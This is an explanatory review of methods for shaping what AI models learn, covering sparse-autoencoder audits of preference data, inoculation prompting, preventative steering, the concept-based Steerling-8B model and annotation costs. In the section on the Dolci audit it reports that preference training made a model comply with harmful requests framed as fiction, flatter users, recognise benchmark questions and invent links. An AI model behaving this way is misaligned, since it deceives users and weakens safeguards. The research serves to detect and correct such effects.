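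The evidence for transfer to new tasks is limited. The learned features worked for new destinations, new preferences and, in one study, a new person, but the robots were still moving around similar objects in similar settings. For the laptop feature to work after the laptop was moved, the training traces had to include the laptop in several positions. In the simulated tests, the true reward was also a weighted sum of a few known features, which suits methods that learn features first. A preference such as "make me comfortable" may not break down into a few features, and a user may not know which movement would demonstrate it.

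Teaching features separately is also risky because a badly taught feature can affect every reward that uses it. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing users what the robot has learned so they can reject a badly learned feature. Users' confidence may also help, since in the study with twelve novices, those who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results.

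## How are a language model's features shaped during training?

A person can teach a robot a missing feature by moving its arm a few times, but a language model forms most of its features in pretraining. There it learns to predict missing words in trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The text contains the right answers, so nobody labels anything, and any property that helps with prediction can become a feature, from grammar to the house style of a website. People couldn't annotate all this text. One corpus discussed below has about 11 billion passages, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 3,500 years without a break.

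Developers have two main ways to let people influence what a model learns. They can leave pretraining unchanged and control what the model learns from a smaller dataset afterwards, or they can have a machine annotate the pretraining text with concepts that people recognise. In both cases, machines do nearly all the labelling, and people make a much smaller number of decisions.

### Seeing what a training example teaches

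*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a text in which simple maths is worked out in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time, and ordinary training provides no way to keep the first change without the second.

To separate the lessons, Goodfire breaks the model's activations into directions with a sparse autoencoder. A language model then describes each direction, based on texts that activate it. (A probe does a narrower job, because someone has to choose its concept and supply examples first.) For direction *i*, the effect of a training text is roughly

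average over tokens *t* of *aᵢₜ* (*vᵢ* · *gₜ*),

where *vᵢ* is the direction, *aᵢₜ* is how active it is at token *t*, and *gₜ* is the gradient at that token. In the pirate example, the directions with large effects included maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

A user could now say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and a program could use the descriptions to find the matching directions. The user would decide only that pirate speech is unwanted, with software identifying the directions, describing them and matching them to the complaint. Goodfire also imagines a language model making the choice for every training text by following written principles, so people would choose only the principles.

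A lasting fix has to change what the training rewards. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the training texts still reward pirate speech and the model eventually learns another way to represent it.

### Auditing preference data before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for the concepts that separate the preferred from the rejected answer in the pairs that developers use to train chatbots. They used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. The process runs like this:

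1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations of a Llama model into about 65,000 directions, and a program groups those that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.
2. The program measures which clusters are more active in the preferred answers and which in the rejected ones.
3. GPT-5-mini describes the clusters, and an interface shows a person the strongest differences, with examples.
4. The person decides which differences the model shouldn't learn and which it should learn more strongly.
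5. Training runs with a change that removes or amplifies those concepts.

In step 2, each pair of answers gets a score for each cluster:

*u* = (directions active in the preferred answer − directions active in the rejected answer) / directions in the cluster.

Suppose a cluster contains four directions related to refusing requests. If one is active in the preferred answer and three are active in the rejected answer, *u* is −0.5, so using this pair trains the model to refuse less.

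The program examines these scores in two ways. In the feature-conditioned view, it groups pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, regardless of which was preferred, and compares the average *u* inside each group with the average outside it. This comparison cancels out dataset-wide patterns, such as longer preferred answers activating more directions. In the prompt-conditioned view, the program takes one type of prompt and finds how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. This can distinguish data that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that trains it to refuse harmless requests for advice.

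Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the data and measured how its answers changed. The feature-conditioned predictions closely matched the measured changes (*R*² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The prompt-conditioned predictions were less accurate (*R*² = 0.58), probably because many types of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data and barely affect the model. The researchers used sparse autoencoder directions for both the predictions and the measurements, so a high *R*² doesn't show that the clusters' descriptions are correct.

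Behavioural tests give better evidence for the descriptions. The audit suggested that Dolci would weaken the model's refusals, and after training the model did comply with more harmful requests on standard benchmarks. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some of the preference pairs responsible, in which the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the preferred answer complies and the rejected answer is a refusal. Ai2 (2026) points out that the researchers could trace the problem to individual pairs because the whole dataset is public.

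The audit also found things that nobody would have thought to test for. One cluster consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers described the scene in detail and the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model became more likely to write such stories.

### Why one reward teaches several lessons

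Preference training tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. If π₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty for change, training looks for the probabilities π(*y*) that maximise

Σ*ᵧ* π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ*ᵧ* π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)].

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so *r*(*y*) − β log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

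π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, which researchers call an exponential tilt. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, the factor splits into one factor per concept:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*s*₁(*y*)/β) × exp(*s*₂(*y*)/β) × …

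Removing an unwanted concept therefore means dividing out its factor. Suppose four kinds of answer are equally likely at first and β is 1. Being correct earns 2 points. Bold type earns 1 point, which nobody intended, because the preferred answers happened to use it more (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Before training | Reward | After training | After training without the points for bold |
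|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 25% | 0 | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Wrong, bold | 25% | 1 | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Correct, plain | 25% | 2 | 23.7% | 44.0% |
| Correct, bold | 25% | 3 | 64.4% | 44.0% |

Ordinary training, which gives points for bold, raises the share of bold answers from 50% to 73%. Without those points, the share stays at 50%. In both cases, 88% of answers are correct.

This works neatly because the two concepts are independent. If the program that detects bold type also scored correct answers half a point higher than wrong ones, subtracting its score would reduce the share of correct answers to 82%.

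### Four ways to change the lesson

Bhalla and colleagues show that four training interventions can all be understood as ways of removing a concept's factor:

| Intervention | What changes during training | How it would work for bold type |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The examples or tokens that the model learns from | Leave out the bold markers, or the pairs where only the preferred answer has them |
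| Inoculation prompting | The prompt | Add "Use plenty of bold type" |
| Activation steering | The model's activations | Add the direction for bold type |
| Reward shaping | The reward, which becomes *r* − λ*s* | Subtract the detector's score for bold type, *s*, multiplied by a chosen strength, λ |

In all four, a person chooses the concept and how strongly to act on it, and a program usually decides which text contains it.

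Developers can limit how much a model learns an unwanted concept by using prompting or steering to encourage that concept during training. If the prompt already asks for bold type, for example, the model doesn't need to change its weights much to produce it. Developers then remove the prompt or the added direction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding a single instruction to the training data effectively reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

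The same idea can be written into the training loss. Dolci's developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The usual loss is −log σ(βΔ). For prompting or steering, Bhalla and colleagues derive the loss

−log σ(βΔ + λΔ*A*),

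where Δ*A* is how much more the prompt or steering raises the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. At the start of training, Δ is 0 and the push to increase it is proportional to σ(−λΔ*A*). Without the intervention this is 0.5. If λΔ*A* is 2, it falls to 0.12, because the prompt already accounts for most of the preference. Reversing the sign raises it to 0.88, so the model learns the concept more strongly.

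Two methods from 2025 directly change what a model computes during fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *preventative steering*, which adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations and stops adding it after fine-tuning. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, deletes the direction from the activations instead, so the model has to learn the task without using it. If an activation is (3, 1) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), steering with a strength of 5 changes the activation to (8, 1), while ablation changes it to (0, 1).

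*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a typical set-up for preventative steering. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,681 samples of "evil" data while adding a fixed direction after the 20th of its 28 layers. A run took about 15 minutes on one GPU. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which used preventative steering as one of its baselines, found that a steering strength of 5 worked better than a strength of 1.

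In both methods, a person decides which trait is unwanted, and the result depends on whether the direction represents that trait. Bhalla and colleagues add that earlier tests of such methods mostly used small, narrow datasets with planted correlations. Dolci is a harder test because it is meant to teach many skills at once.

### How well do the interventions work?

Bhalla and colleagues first planted five traits in the data, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an earlier stage of training, then made new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the Dolci dataset. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions.

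All four interventions substantially reduced the planted traits. Filtering out individual tokens worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words. The researchers knew which trait to remove and had made examples of it, so these results show what the interventions can do once someone has correctly identified the problem.

The researchers then tried to remove one formatting habit at a time, choosing from bold type, emojis, horizontal lines, tables and dashes, which a program could count exactly without a language model's judgement. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, often bringing formatting back to its level before preference training with little loss of accuracy on other tasks.

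Removing one formatting habit usually reduced the others too. A probe trained to detect bold type seemed to detect decorated text in general. Directions from a sparse autoencoder were more specific, but removing them reduced formatting less, perhaps because the autoencoder had split bold type into several directions for different contexts. None of these tools can yet reliably reduce emojis without also reducing tables.

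Restoring refusals was a different problem, because the researchers wanted the model to learn more of a concept than it would from the data. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can keep a model from learning a bad behavior from the data, but it can't train the opposite behavior. Prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it.

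Steering the preferred answers toward refusal unexpectedly made the refusal direction less effective at controlling the trained model. The data still trained the model to comply, and the model seems to have learned to do so despite the steering. Adding the refusal direction to the rejected answers worked better because it accounted for the refusals in those answers, which weakened the training signal against refusing.

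Narrow behaviours were the hardest to change. The audit found that training on Dolci led the model to flatter people who asked dubious physics questions, write questionable fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions and invent links to sensitive resources. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, which Goodfire says were still more common than before preference training. Filtering the preference data may have failed for the fan fiction partly because an earlier training dataset contained many more such stories.

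A trait was easier to strengthen when the model could already express it clearly. Reward shaping made a model steadily more playful as λ increased, but its benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion. Developers can also use a probe's output as a reward, although researchers disagree about whether a probe stays reliable when a model trains on it.

### Adding concepts during pretraining

All these methods start with features a model has already formed. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead added named concepts during pretraining. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose internal representation includes values for 33,732 concepts.

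The concepts come from Atlas, a library that the researchers built mostly by machine:

| Step | What machines decided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages | Which kinds of text to sample, and what to describe, such as topic, purpose and tone |
| Forming concepts | Programs grouped 14 million different tags, and a language model named the groups and merged near-duplicates | How many groups to start with (80,000) and how coherent a group had to be |
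| Annotating the corpus | A smaller model learned from 2.3 million passages and then labelled about 11 billion | About 126 extra labels for tone, demographic groups and alignment |

People therefore chose fewer than 1% of the labels directly. The rest came from patterns in the tags. For example, "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall into the same group, which a language model would name.

The final annotations are rougher than the original tags. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present, a language-model judge gave the annotator's labels an average of 2.94 and concepts taken from the original tags an average of 3.50. On small samples from the earlier steps, people's ratings were about 0.4 higher than the judge's.

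### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless group, so Madsen and colleagues tested the concepts with people. For each concept, they found words that were unusually common in the passages labelled with it, using

lift = *P*(word | concept) / *P*(word).

If "pitcher" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about baseball and 0.002% of all words, its lift is 100.

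In the first part of the study, nine people saw only these words for a sample of 100 concepts. They had to suggest a name and rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. Their 303 ratings averaged 3.52. About 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own.

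| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |
| A deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

The low ratings for the wrong names show that participants didn't simply accept any plausible name. But the language model had an advantage over the human writers, because it had seen 50 to 100 tags for each concept while they had seen only the words. The study also covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. More importantly, it tested whether names fit lists of words. Participants didn't check whether the annotator had labelled the right passages, or whether Steerling's internal values mean what the names suggest.

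### How Steerling uses the concepts

Steerling has a concept module just before its final layer. As in some of the concept bottleneck models for images, it includes a channel for information that the named concepts miss. The module splits the model's representation *h* of each token into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε.

The first part, *k̂* = Σ*ᵢ* *kᵢKᵢ*, comes from the named concepts, where *Kᵢ* is the learned direction for concept *i* and *kᵢ* is the model's probability that the concept is present. The second part, *û*, has the same form but uses about 100,000 concepts that the model finds by itself and that have no names at first. The last part, ε, is the remainder.

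The final layer is linear, so the score for each possible output word is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose "pitcher" gets 3.0 points from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and −0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 4.0. Someone could break down the 3.0 to see how much came from the concept "baseball".

The three parts always add up to *h*, so the module doesn't by itself force any information through the named concepts. That depends on training, which minimises

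language loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss.

- **Language loss** measures how well the model fills in hidden words. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden tokens and can fill in those within a block in any order.
- **Concept loss** compares the model's concept values with the annotator's labels. A label covers a whole passage, while the model makes a prediction for each token, so the program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Π*ₜ* (1 − *kₜ*). If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the result is 0.76.
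- **Reconstruction loss** trains the unnamed concepts to represent what is left of *h* after subtracting the correct named concepts.
- **Independence loss** penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't encode the same information.

The concept loss counts a concept as absent if the annotator didn't label it, so the annotator's omissions become part of what Steerling learns.

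Early in pretraining, the program always replaced the model's concept values with the annotator's labels. Later it did so only about half the time, and by the end of the next training stage it had stopped. This substitution limits leakage through the named concepts. The program also randomly dropped the remainder during training so that the model would rely on it less.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to Steerling's word scores, counting both named and unnamed concepts. In the "pitcher" example, the same measure would be 90%, but the named concepts would account for only 60%.

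A user can also steer Steerling by adding a concept's direction to its activations. At first this often failed, and for about a third of the less common concepts, the concept's value stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. Pretraining had not included such changes, so they added short training phases with labels for individual tokens. Steering then improved from 1.02 to 1.15, out of a maximum of 2, on a combined measure of how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version.

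### Does Steerling's design make it less capable?

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept module limits models' performance by training small models with and without it, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold. They trained both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next word. The module had only a small, fixed effect on how efficiently the models improved with more computation. It made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling.

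Larger training runs also improved results on four concept measures. The models predicted the annotator's labels more accurately, separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly and relied less on the remainder. A language-model judge also rated the words most strongly linked to each concept as a better fit for its name. These trends are encouraging, but all four measures depend on machine-made concepts, labels or judgements, so they can't show that larger models come closer to what people mean.

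The researchers compared the full-size Steerling with models that other developers had trained using 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) and on six benchmarks afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
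| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 10% below the other models' average, but 23% below OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average. The other models all date from early 2025 or earlier.

Instruction tuning slightly increased the concept module's contribution, to 89.3%. But it also nearly doubled the independence loss, from 1.55 to 2.86, which means the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more.

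The benchmark scores can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept module. The models differ in training data and computation, and most of them, unlike Steerling, predict one word at a time. Steerling also had training problems, including too little maths and code in its original data. A direct test would need a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module.

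## What does this supervision cost compared with ordinary labels?

Machines do nearly all the labelling for language models, but most of the other methods still depend on people. Someone who marks words or labels beaks could spend the same time on ordinary task labels, and the model might improve just as much. There are four costs to compare:

- the time a person takes to give one answer
- the number of answers that training needs
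- the expertise the person needs, since a radiologist's hour costs far more than a crowdworker's
- the accuracy or computation that the method gives up, such as the accuracy that bottleneck models lost on the birds, or the slightly less efficient training of Steerling-8B.

A fair comparison gives each method the same amount of time from equally skilled annotators, and uses the same kind of model, tuning and test. Many experiments instead fix the number of examples. That makes sense when examples are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease, but it favours the richer supervision when they are plentiful, because an example with ten concept labels takes more work to label than one without.

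### Judging words and judging documents

Raghavan, Madani and Jones timed eight volunteers, who took an average of 2.82 seconds to judge whether a word was relevant and 14.31 seconds to judge a document. The volunteers saw each word by itself, and the researchers expect people would be faster with a list, which gives some context.

But their program asks about ten words for every document, so the words in each round take about twice as long as the document. A run that ends with seven labelled documents includes five such rounds, because the program starts with two documents. Multiplying the measured times for each topic by the number of answers gives this comparison with a run that uses 22 documents and no words:

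| Topic | Time for 7 documents and 50 words | F1 | Time for 22 documents | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 3.8 min | 0.60 | 4.6 min | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 5.3 min | 0.60 | 7.3 min | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 4.0 min | 0.73 | 4.8 min | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 3.5 min | 0.29 | 4.7 min | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 3.5 min | 0.60 | 4.8 min | 0.08 |

On the first four topics, the run without word feedback took one or two minutes longer and produced a slightly better classifier. With equal time, the two classifiers would probably have performed similarly. On Hurricane Mitch, word feedback produced a far better classifier in less time. The large gains at seven documents therefore partly reflect extra human work, except where a single name identifies the topic.

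Requesting feedback on fewer words would reduce the annotator's work. The most useful words tend to come up early. In the simulated runs on cars and motorcycles, the program always presented "car" for feedback at some point, and in 70% of runs it did so in the first round. On Hurricane Mitch, word feedback brought little further gain after ten rounds.

Judging words may also take less expertise than labelling documents. One volunteer without a background in finance labelled documents poorly because she often confused news about earnings with news about acquisitions. But she missed only six of the 20 most informative words and wrongly accepted five others. Her answers about words raised the classifier's learning speed from 0.10 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no faster than labelling random documents. However, the volunteers rated words as slightly harder to judge than documents, and those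 who knew little about a topic found words very hard.

### Highlighting the reasons for a label

Someone who has just read a document to label it already knows what decided the label, so marking the evidence should take little extra time. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) tested this on film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Annotators labeled each review positive or negative and highlighted the phrases, called rationales, that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it.

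For each rationale, their program makes a copy of the review without that phrase. The classifier should be less sure about the copy. If **x** holds the word values of the original, **v** those of the copy, **w** the classifier's weights and *y* the label (+1 or −1), training aims for

*y* (**w** · **x** − **w** · **v**) ≥ μ,

where μ is the required drop in the score. The program can ignore this condition at a price, since some rationales are poor. The copies work the opposite way from those in CAIPI, where the program changes an irrelevant part and keeps the label.

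Two paid students and two of the researchers labelled 50 reviews without rationales and another 50 with them. Because reviews differ in length, the table gives the time per kilobyte, or roughly 1,000 characters:

| Annotator | Rationales per review | Label alone | Label and rationales | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 5.0 | 15 s | 24 s | 1.6 |
| Second student | 10.1 | 7 s | 30 s | 4.5 |
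| First researcher | 6.5 | 9 s | 17 s | 1.9 |
| Second researcher | 11.4 | 25 s | 61 s | 2.4 |

For three of the four annotators, highlighting rationales roughly doubled the time. It added proportionally more for the second student, who was by far the fastest at labelling. All four took less time when they labelled and highlighted in one pass than when they did the two tasks separately.

To test the benefit, Zaidan and colleagues used rationales from a single annotator, one of the researchers:

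| Reviews with labels | No rationales | Rationales on half | Rationales on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Suppose an annotator has labelled 800 reviews, and writing rationales doubles the time each review takes. Labelling another 800 would raise accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5%. Adding rationales to 400 of the first 800 would raise it to 89.2% and take about half as long, or somewhat more because the annotator would have to reread the reviews. Rationales seem to be the better use of time here, though the test set had only 200 reviews, so the difference between 88.5% and 89.2% is one or two reviews. At the second student's pace, adding the rationales would take longer than labelling the extra reviews.

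The results also suggest that rationales are worth collecting for only some of the examples. Adding them to the second half of the reviews improved accuracy by 0.1 points with 800 reviews and 0.5 points with 1,600.

### What ten hours buys

These timings let us work out what one person could do in ten hours. Koh and colleagues don't report how long a concept label takes, so we assume that a person who has already read a document needs three more seconds for each concept. A more pessimistic assumption is that each concept label takes as long as a task label, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider possible.

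| What the person provides | Time per item | Result of ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels | 14.31 s per document | About 2,500 documents |
| Task labels with rationales, at twice the time | 28.6 s per document | About 1,260 documents |
| Task labels and ten concept labels, at 3 s per concept | 44.3 s per document | About 810 documents |
| Task labels and ten concept labels, at 14.31 s per concept | 157.4 s per document | About 230 documents |
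| Relevance of words | 2.82 s per word | About 12,800 words |

If most of the benefit comes from the first hundred word judgements, there is little reason to collect 12,800. An annotator could judge a hundred words in less than five minutes and spend the rest of the time labelling documents, giving up only about 20 document labels.

In the concept rows, annotation time depends heavily on how long it takes to understand an example. Adding ten concept labels triples the annotation time for a document if reading takes most of the time, but multiplies it by 11 if every concept needs a fresh examination.

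Labelling classes instead of individual examples can save much more time. If an annotator answers one question for each of the 28 groups of bird concepts, at three seconds per answer, annotating all 11,788 photographs would take about 275 hours, while annotating the 200 species would take less than five. But the annotator would need to know the species or have a field guide, and every photograph of a species would get the same labels, as with majority voting.

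### When do concept labels save examples?

Concept labels are worth their cost if they sufficiently reduce the number of examples needed for training. Koh and colleagues analysed this for a simple case in which all relationships are linear. Each example has *d* input variables and *k* concepts. The concepts are weighted sums of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the task label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². Both noise terms include annotators' mistakes and anything the inputs or concepts can't predict.

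They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a standard model that predicts the label directly from the inputs. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the inputs. As the number of examples grows,

excess error of the bottleneck / excess error of the standard model ≤ [(*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

The formula follows from how many weights each model has to estimate, and how much noise affects them. With *n* examples, where *n* is large:

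- The standard model estimates *d* weights, with both kinds of noise affecting the label. Its excess error is about (σ_Y² + σ_C²) *d*/*n*.
- The bottleneck first learns the concepts from the *d* inputs, where only concept noise matters. This adds about σ_C² *d*/*n*.
- It then estimates *k* weights from the concepts to the label, which adds at most about σ_Y² *k*/*n*.

Adding the bottleneck's two terms and dividing by the standard model's error gives the bound. With 100 inputs, 10 concepts, label noise of 1 and 1,000 examples, it works out like this:

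| Concept noise σ_C² | Standard model's excess error | Bottleneck's excess error, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Concept labels help most when there are few concepts compared with inputs, and when the inputs predict the concepts much more reliably than the concepts predict the label.

Because excess error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the standard model needs about 5.5 times as many examples to match the bottleneck in the first row, and 1.8 times as many in the second. In the ten-hour budget, adding ten concept labels at three seconds each made a document take 3.1 times as long to label. The concept labels would therefore save time in the first case but add time in the second. If each concept label took as long as a task label, they would add time in both cases.

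Even this calculation overstates the saving, because it counts only one of the two sets of *n* examples that the proof uses to train the bottleneck's two parts. Counting both would cancel the saving in the first case. The proof also assumes that the concept list contains all the information the inputs carry about the label, which was not true of the clothing pictures or PartImageNet.

### Fewer X-rays, but more labels

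Koh and colleagues also retrained their models on smaller random samples to measure the saving in data directly. On the knee X-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed only about 25% of the data to match the standard network trained on all of it.

The full training set had 21,340 X-rays, each with one severity grade. A quarter of the set is about 5,300 X-rays, each with ten concept values and a grade, for a total of about 59,000 labels. The bottleneck needed only a quarter of the images but almost three times as many labels. If we count each radiologist's reading separately, the bottleneck needed about 75,000 readings, compared with 43,000 for the full set, a smaller gap because two radiologists assessed each grade. The actual number of concept readings was lower, since the researchers filled in some of the values as zeros.

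This supervision can still be worth its cost in medicine. Koh and colleagues point out that a new example may require an invasive or expensive procedure on a patient, while a doctor already looking at an image may be able to add a few annotations cheaply. New photographs of common birds are much easier to get.

The bird experiment showed no comparable saving. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard network with few images, but the sequential and independent versions were less accurate at every dataset size. One likely reason is that the radiologists' labels add information about each X-ray, while the majority-vote labels add only information about which properties the species share.

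### Labelling fewer concepts

Labeling fewer concepts for each example also reduces the cost. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by training models on random subsets of the 112 bird concepts, drawing five subsets of each size. Plain bottleneck models lost accuracy as the number of concepts fell, while concept embedding models and models with an unnamed channel lost little.

The concept embedding model was almost as accurate with 28 concepts as with all 112, so labelling the other 84 for the roughly 6,000 images would have added about 500,000 labels and very little accuracy. But a person can correct only the concepts the model has learned to predict. If an application depends on such corrections, the choice of concepts matters more than these random subsets suggest.

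The extra computation was small by comparison. The concept embedding model took less than 10% longer than a plain bottleneck model per pass through the data, and needed about the same number of passes. Simulating corrections during training added almost no computation.

### Replacing the annotator with a model

Label-free concept bottlenecks, which researchers began to build in 2023, avoid the cost of human concept labels. A language model generates the list of concepts, and CLIP scores how well each one fits an image. Machine labels are now common elsewhere too, including the synthetic similarity judgements in AligNet.

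*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of these early methods. A language model may list properties that a photograph can't show, such as "spicy" or "loud", or that don't help with the task. Researchers also found in 2023 that replacing the concepts with random words could give similar task accuracy, because of leakage.

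De Santis and colleagues instead take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's activations into directions. The program discards directions that are hardly ever active, as long as this barely affects the network's predictions.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that can also process images, receives ten images that activate a direction and ten that don't. Half of the second group look similar to the first. It then suggests a name for the direction, and the program merges near-duplicate names.
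3. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each concept, in grids of 25. This is much cheaper than labelling them one by one, but slightly less accurate.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a linear layer learns to predict the task label from a small number of concepts.

The third step takes about 40 requests per concept. At three seconds per label, a person would need 50 minutes for each concept, or 83 hours for 100. The step is necessary because a direction's name is only a guess about what the direction detects. The new layer learns to match the labels for the named concept instead of copying the direction.

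The researchers report that their models were more accurate than earlier bottleneck models when both were limited to the same number of concepts per decision. They also see an advantage in not starting from a human list of concepts, since a model may have learned something experts haven't. For example, other researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

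### What people still have to check

Sparse autoencoders can produce thousands of concepts, too many for anyone to review. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, therefore select a small set before naming any of them. Their program compares a simple model that uses only the selected concepts with a black-box "teacher" trained on the same task. In each round, it finds the examples on which the two differ most and the parts of those examples that only the teacher relies on. It then considers concepts that are active there and gives each one the score

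*sⱼ* = ‖*cⱼ*ᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*cⱼ*‖,

where *cⱼ* contains the concept's activations across the dataset and *R* is the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts can't predict. A concept scores highly if its activations closely follow the remaining differences. The program adds the highest-scoring concept and repeats the process.

The final model also learns to predict from only the first few concepts in the list, so it can stop early on easy examples. Across six image and two text datasets, AnyBottle stayed close to the teacher's accuracy while using roughly a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods without human annotation.

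Stammer and colleagues say that a person should still check the proposed names. If checking one takes a minute, 40 names take less than an hour and 5,000 take more than two working weeks. The check can also reveal a correctly named concept that the model shouldn't use. If the teacher classifies birds by the water behind them, the program is likely to select a concept for water, since it is designed to reproduce the teacher's answers.

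When no person defines the concepts, there is also no independent standard for judging them. A radiologist's annotations establish what counts as a bone spur in a particular dataset. If GPT-4.1 provides the labels, high concept accuracy means only that the model's predictions match GPT-4.1's labels. No one decides in advance which concepts matter either, so the list may omit one that a doctor considers essential. Checking the concept names can't fully replace these decisions, because a concept can have a suitable name and still be labeled incorrectly.

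### The costs side by side

The table compares the main methods, but for masks and odd-one-out judgements it gives the number of answers instead of the time they took. A direct comparison would have similar groups of people each spend ten hours providing either task labels, concept labels, masks or word judgements for the same task, but each of these experiments measured only part of that.

| Method | Unit of feedback | Measured cost | Benefit | Were real people timed? |
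|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word feedback | One word's relevance to a topic | 2.82 s per word, against 14.31 s per document | Much better on one of five topics for less time; probably about even on the others | Yes, eight people, though simulated training runs reused their answers |
| Rationales | Highlighted phrases in a labelled review | 1.6 to 4.5 times as long as the label alone | Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2% with 1,600 reviews | Yes, four people |
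| Concept labels for X-rays | Ten signs of osteoarthritis per image | Up to 11 labels per image instead of one | Matched the standard network with about a quarter of the images | No |
| Concept labels for birds, with concept embeddings | 28 or 112 properties per image | Less than 10% more training time than a plain bottleneck | 76.8% or 77.1% accuracy, against 73.4% without concept labels | No |
| Masks | A region marked as irrelevant | About 1,000 masks, or 50 if every training batch included some | Switched a network from one rule to another that fitted equally well | No, the masks were simulated |
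| Odd-one-out judgements | One choice among three images | 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people | The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7% | In the later Levels dataset, to study uncertainty instead of cost |
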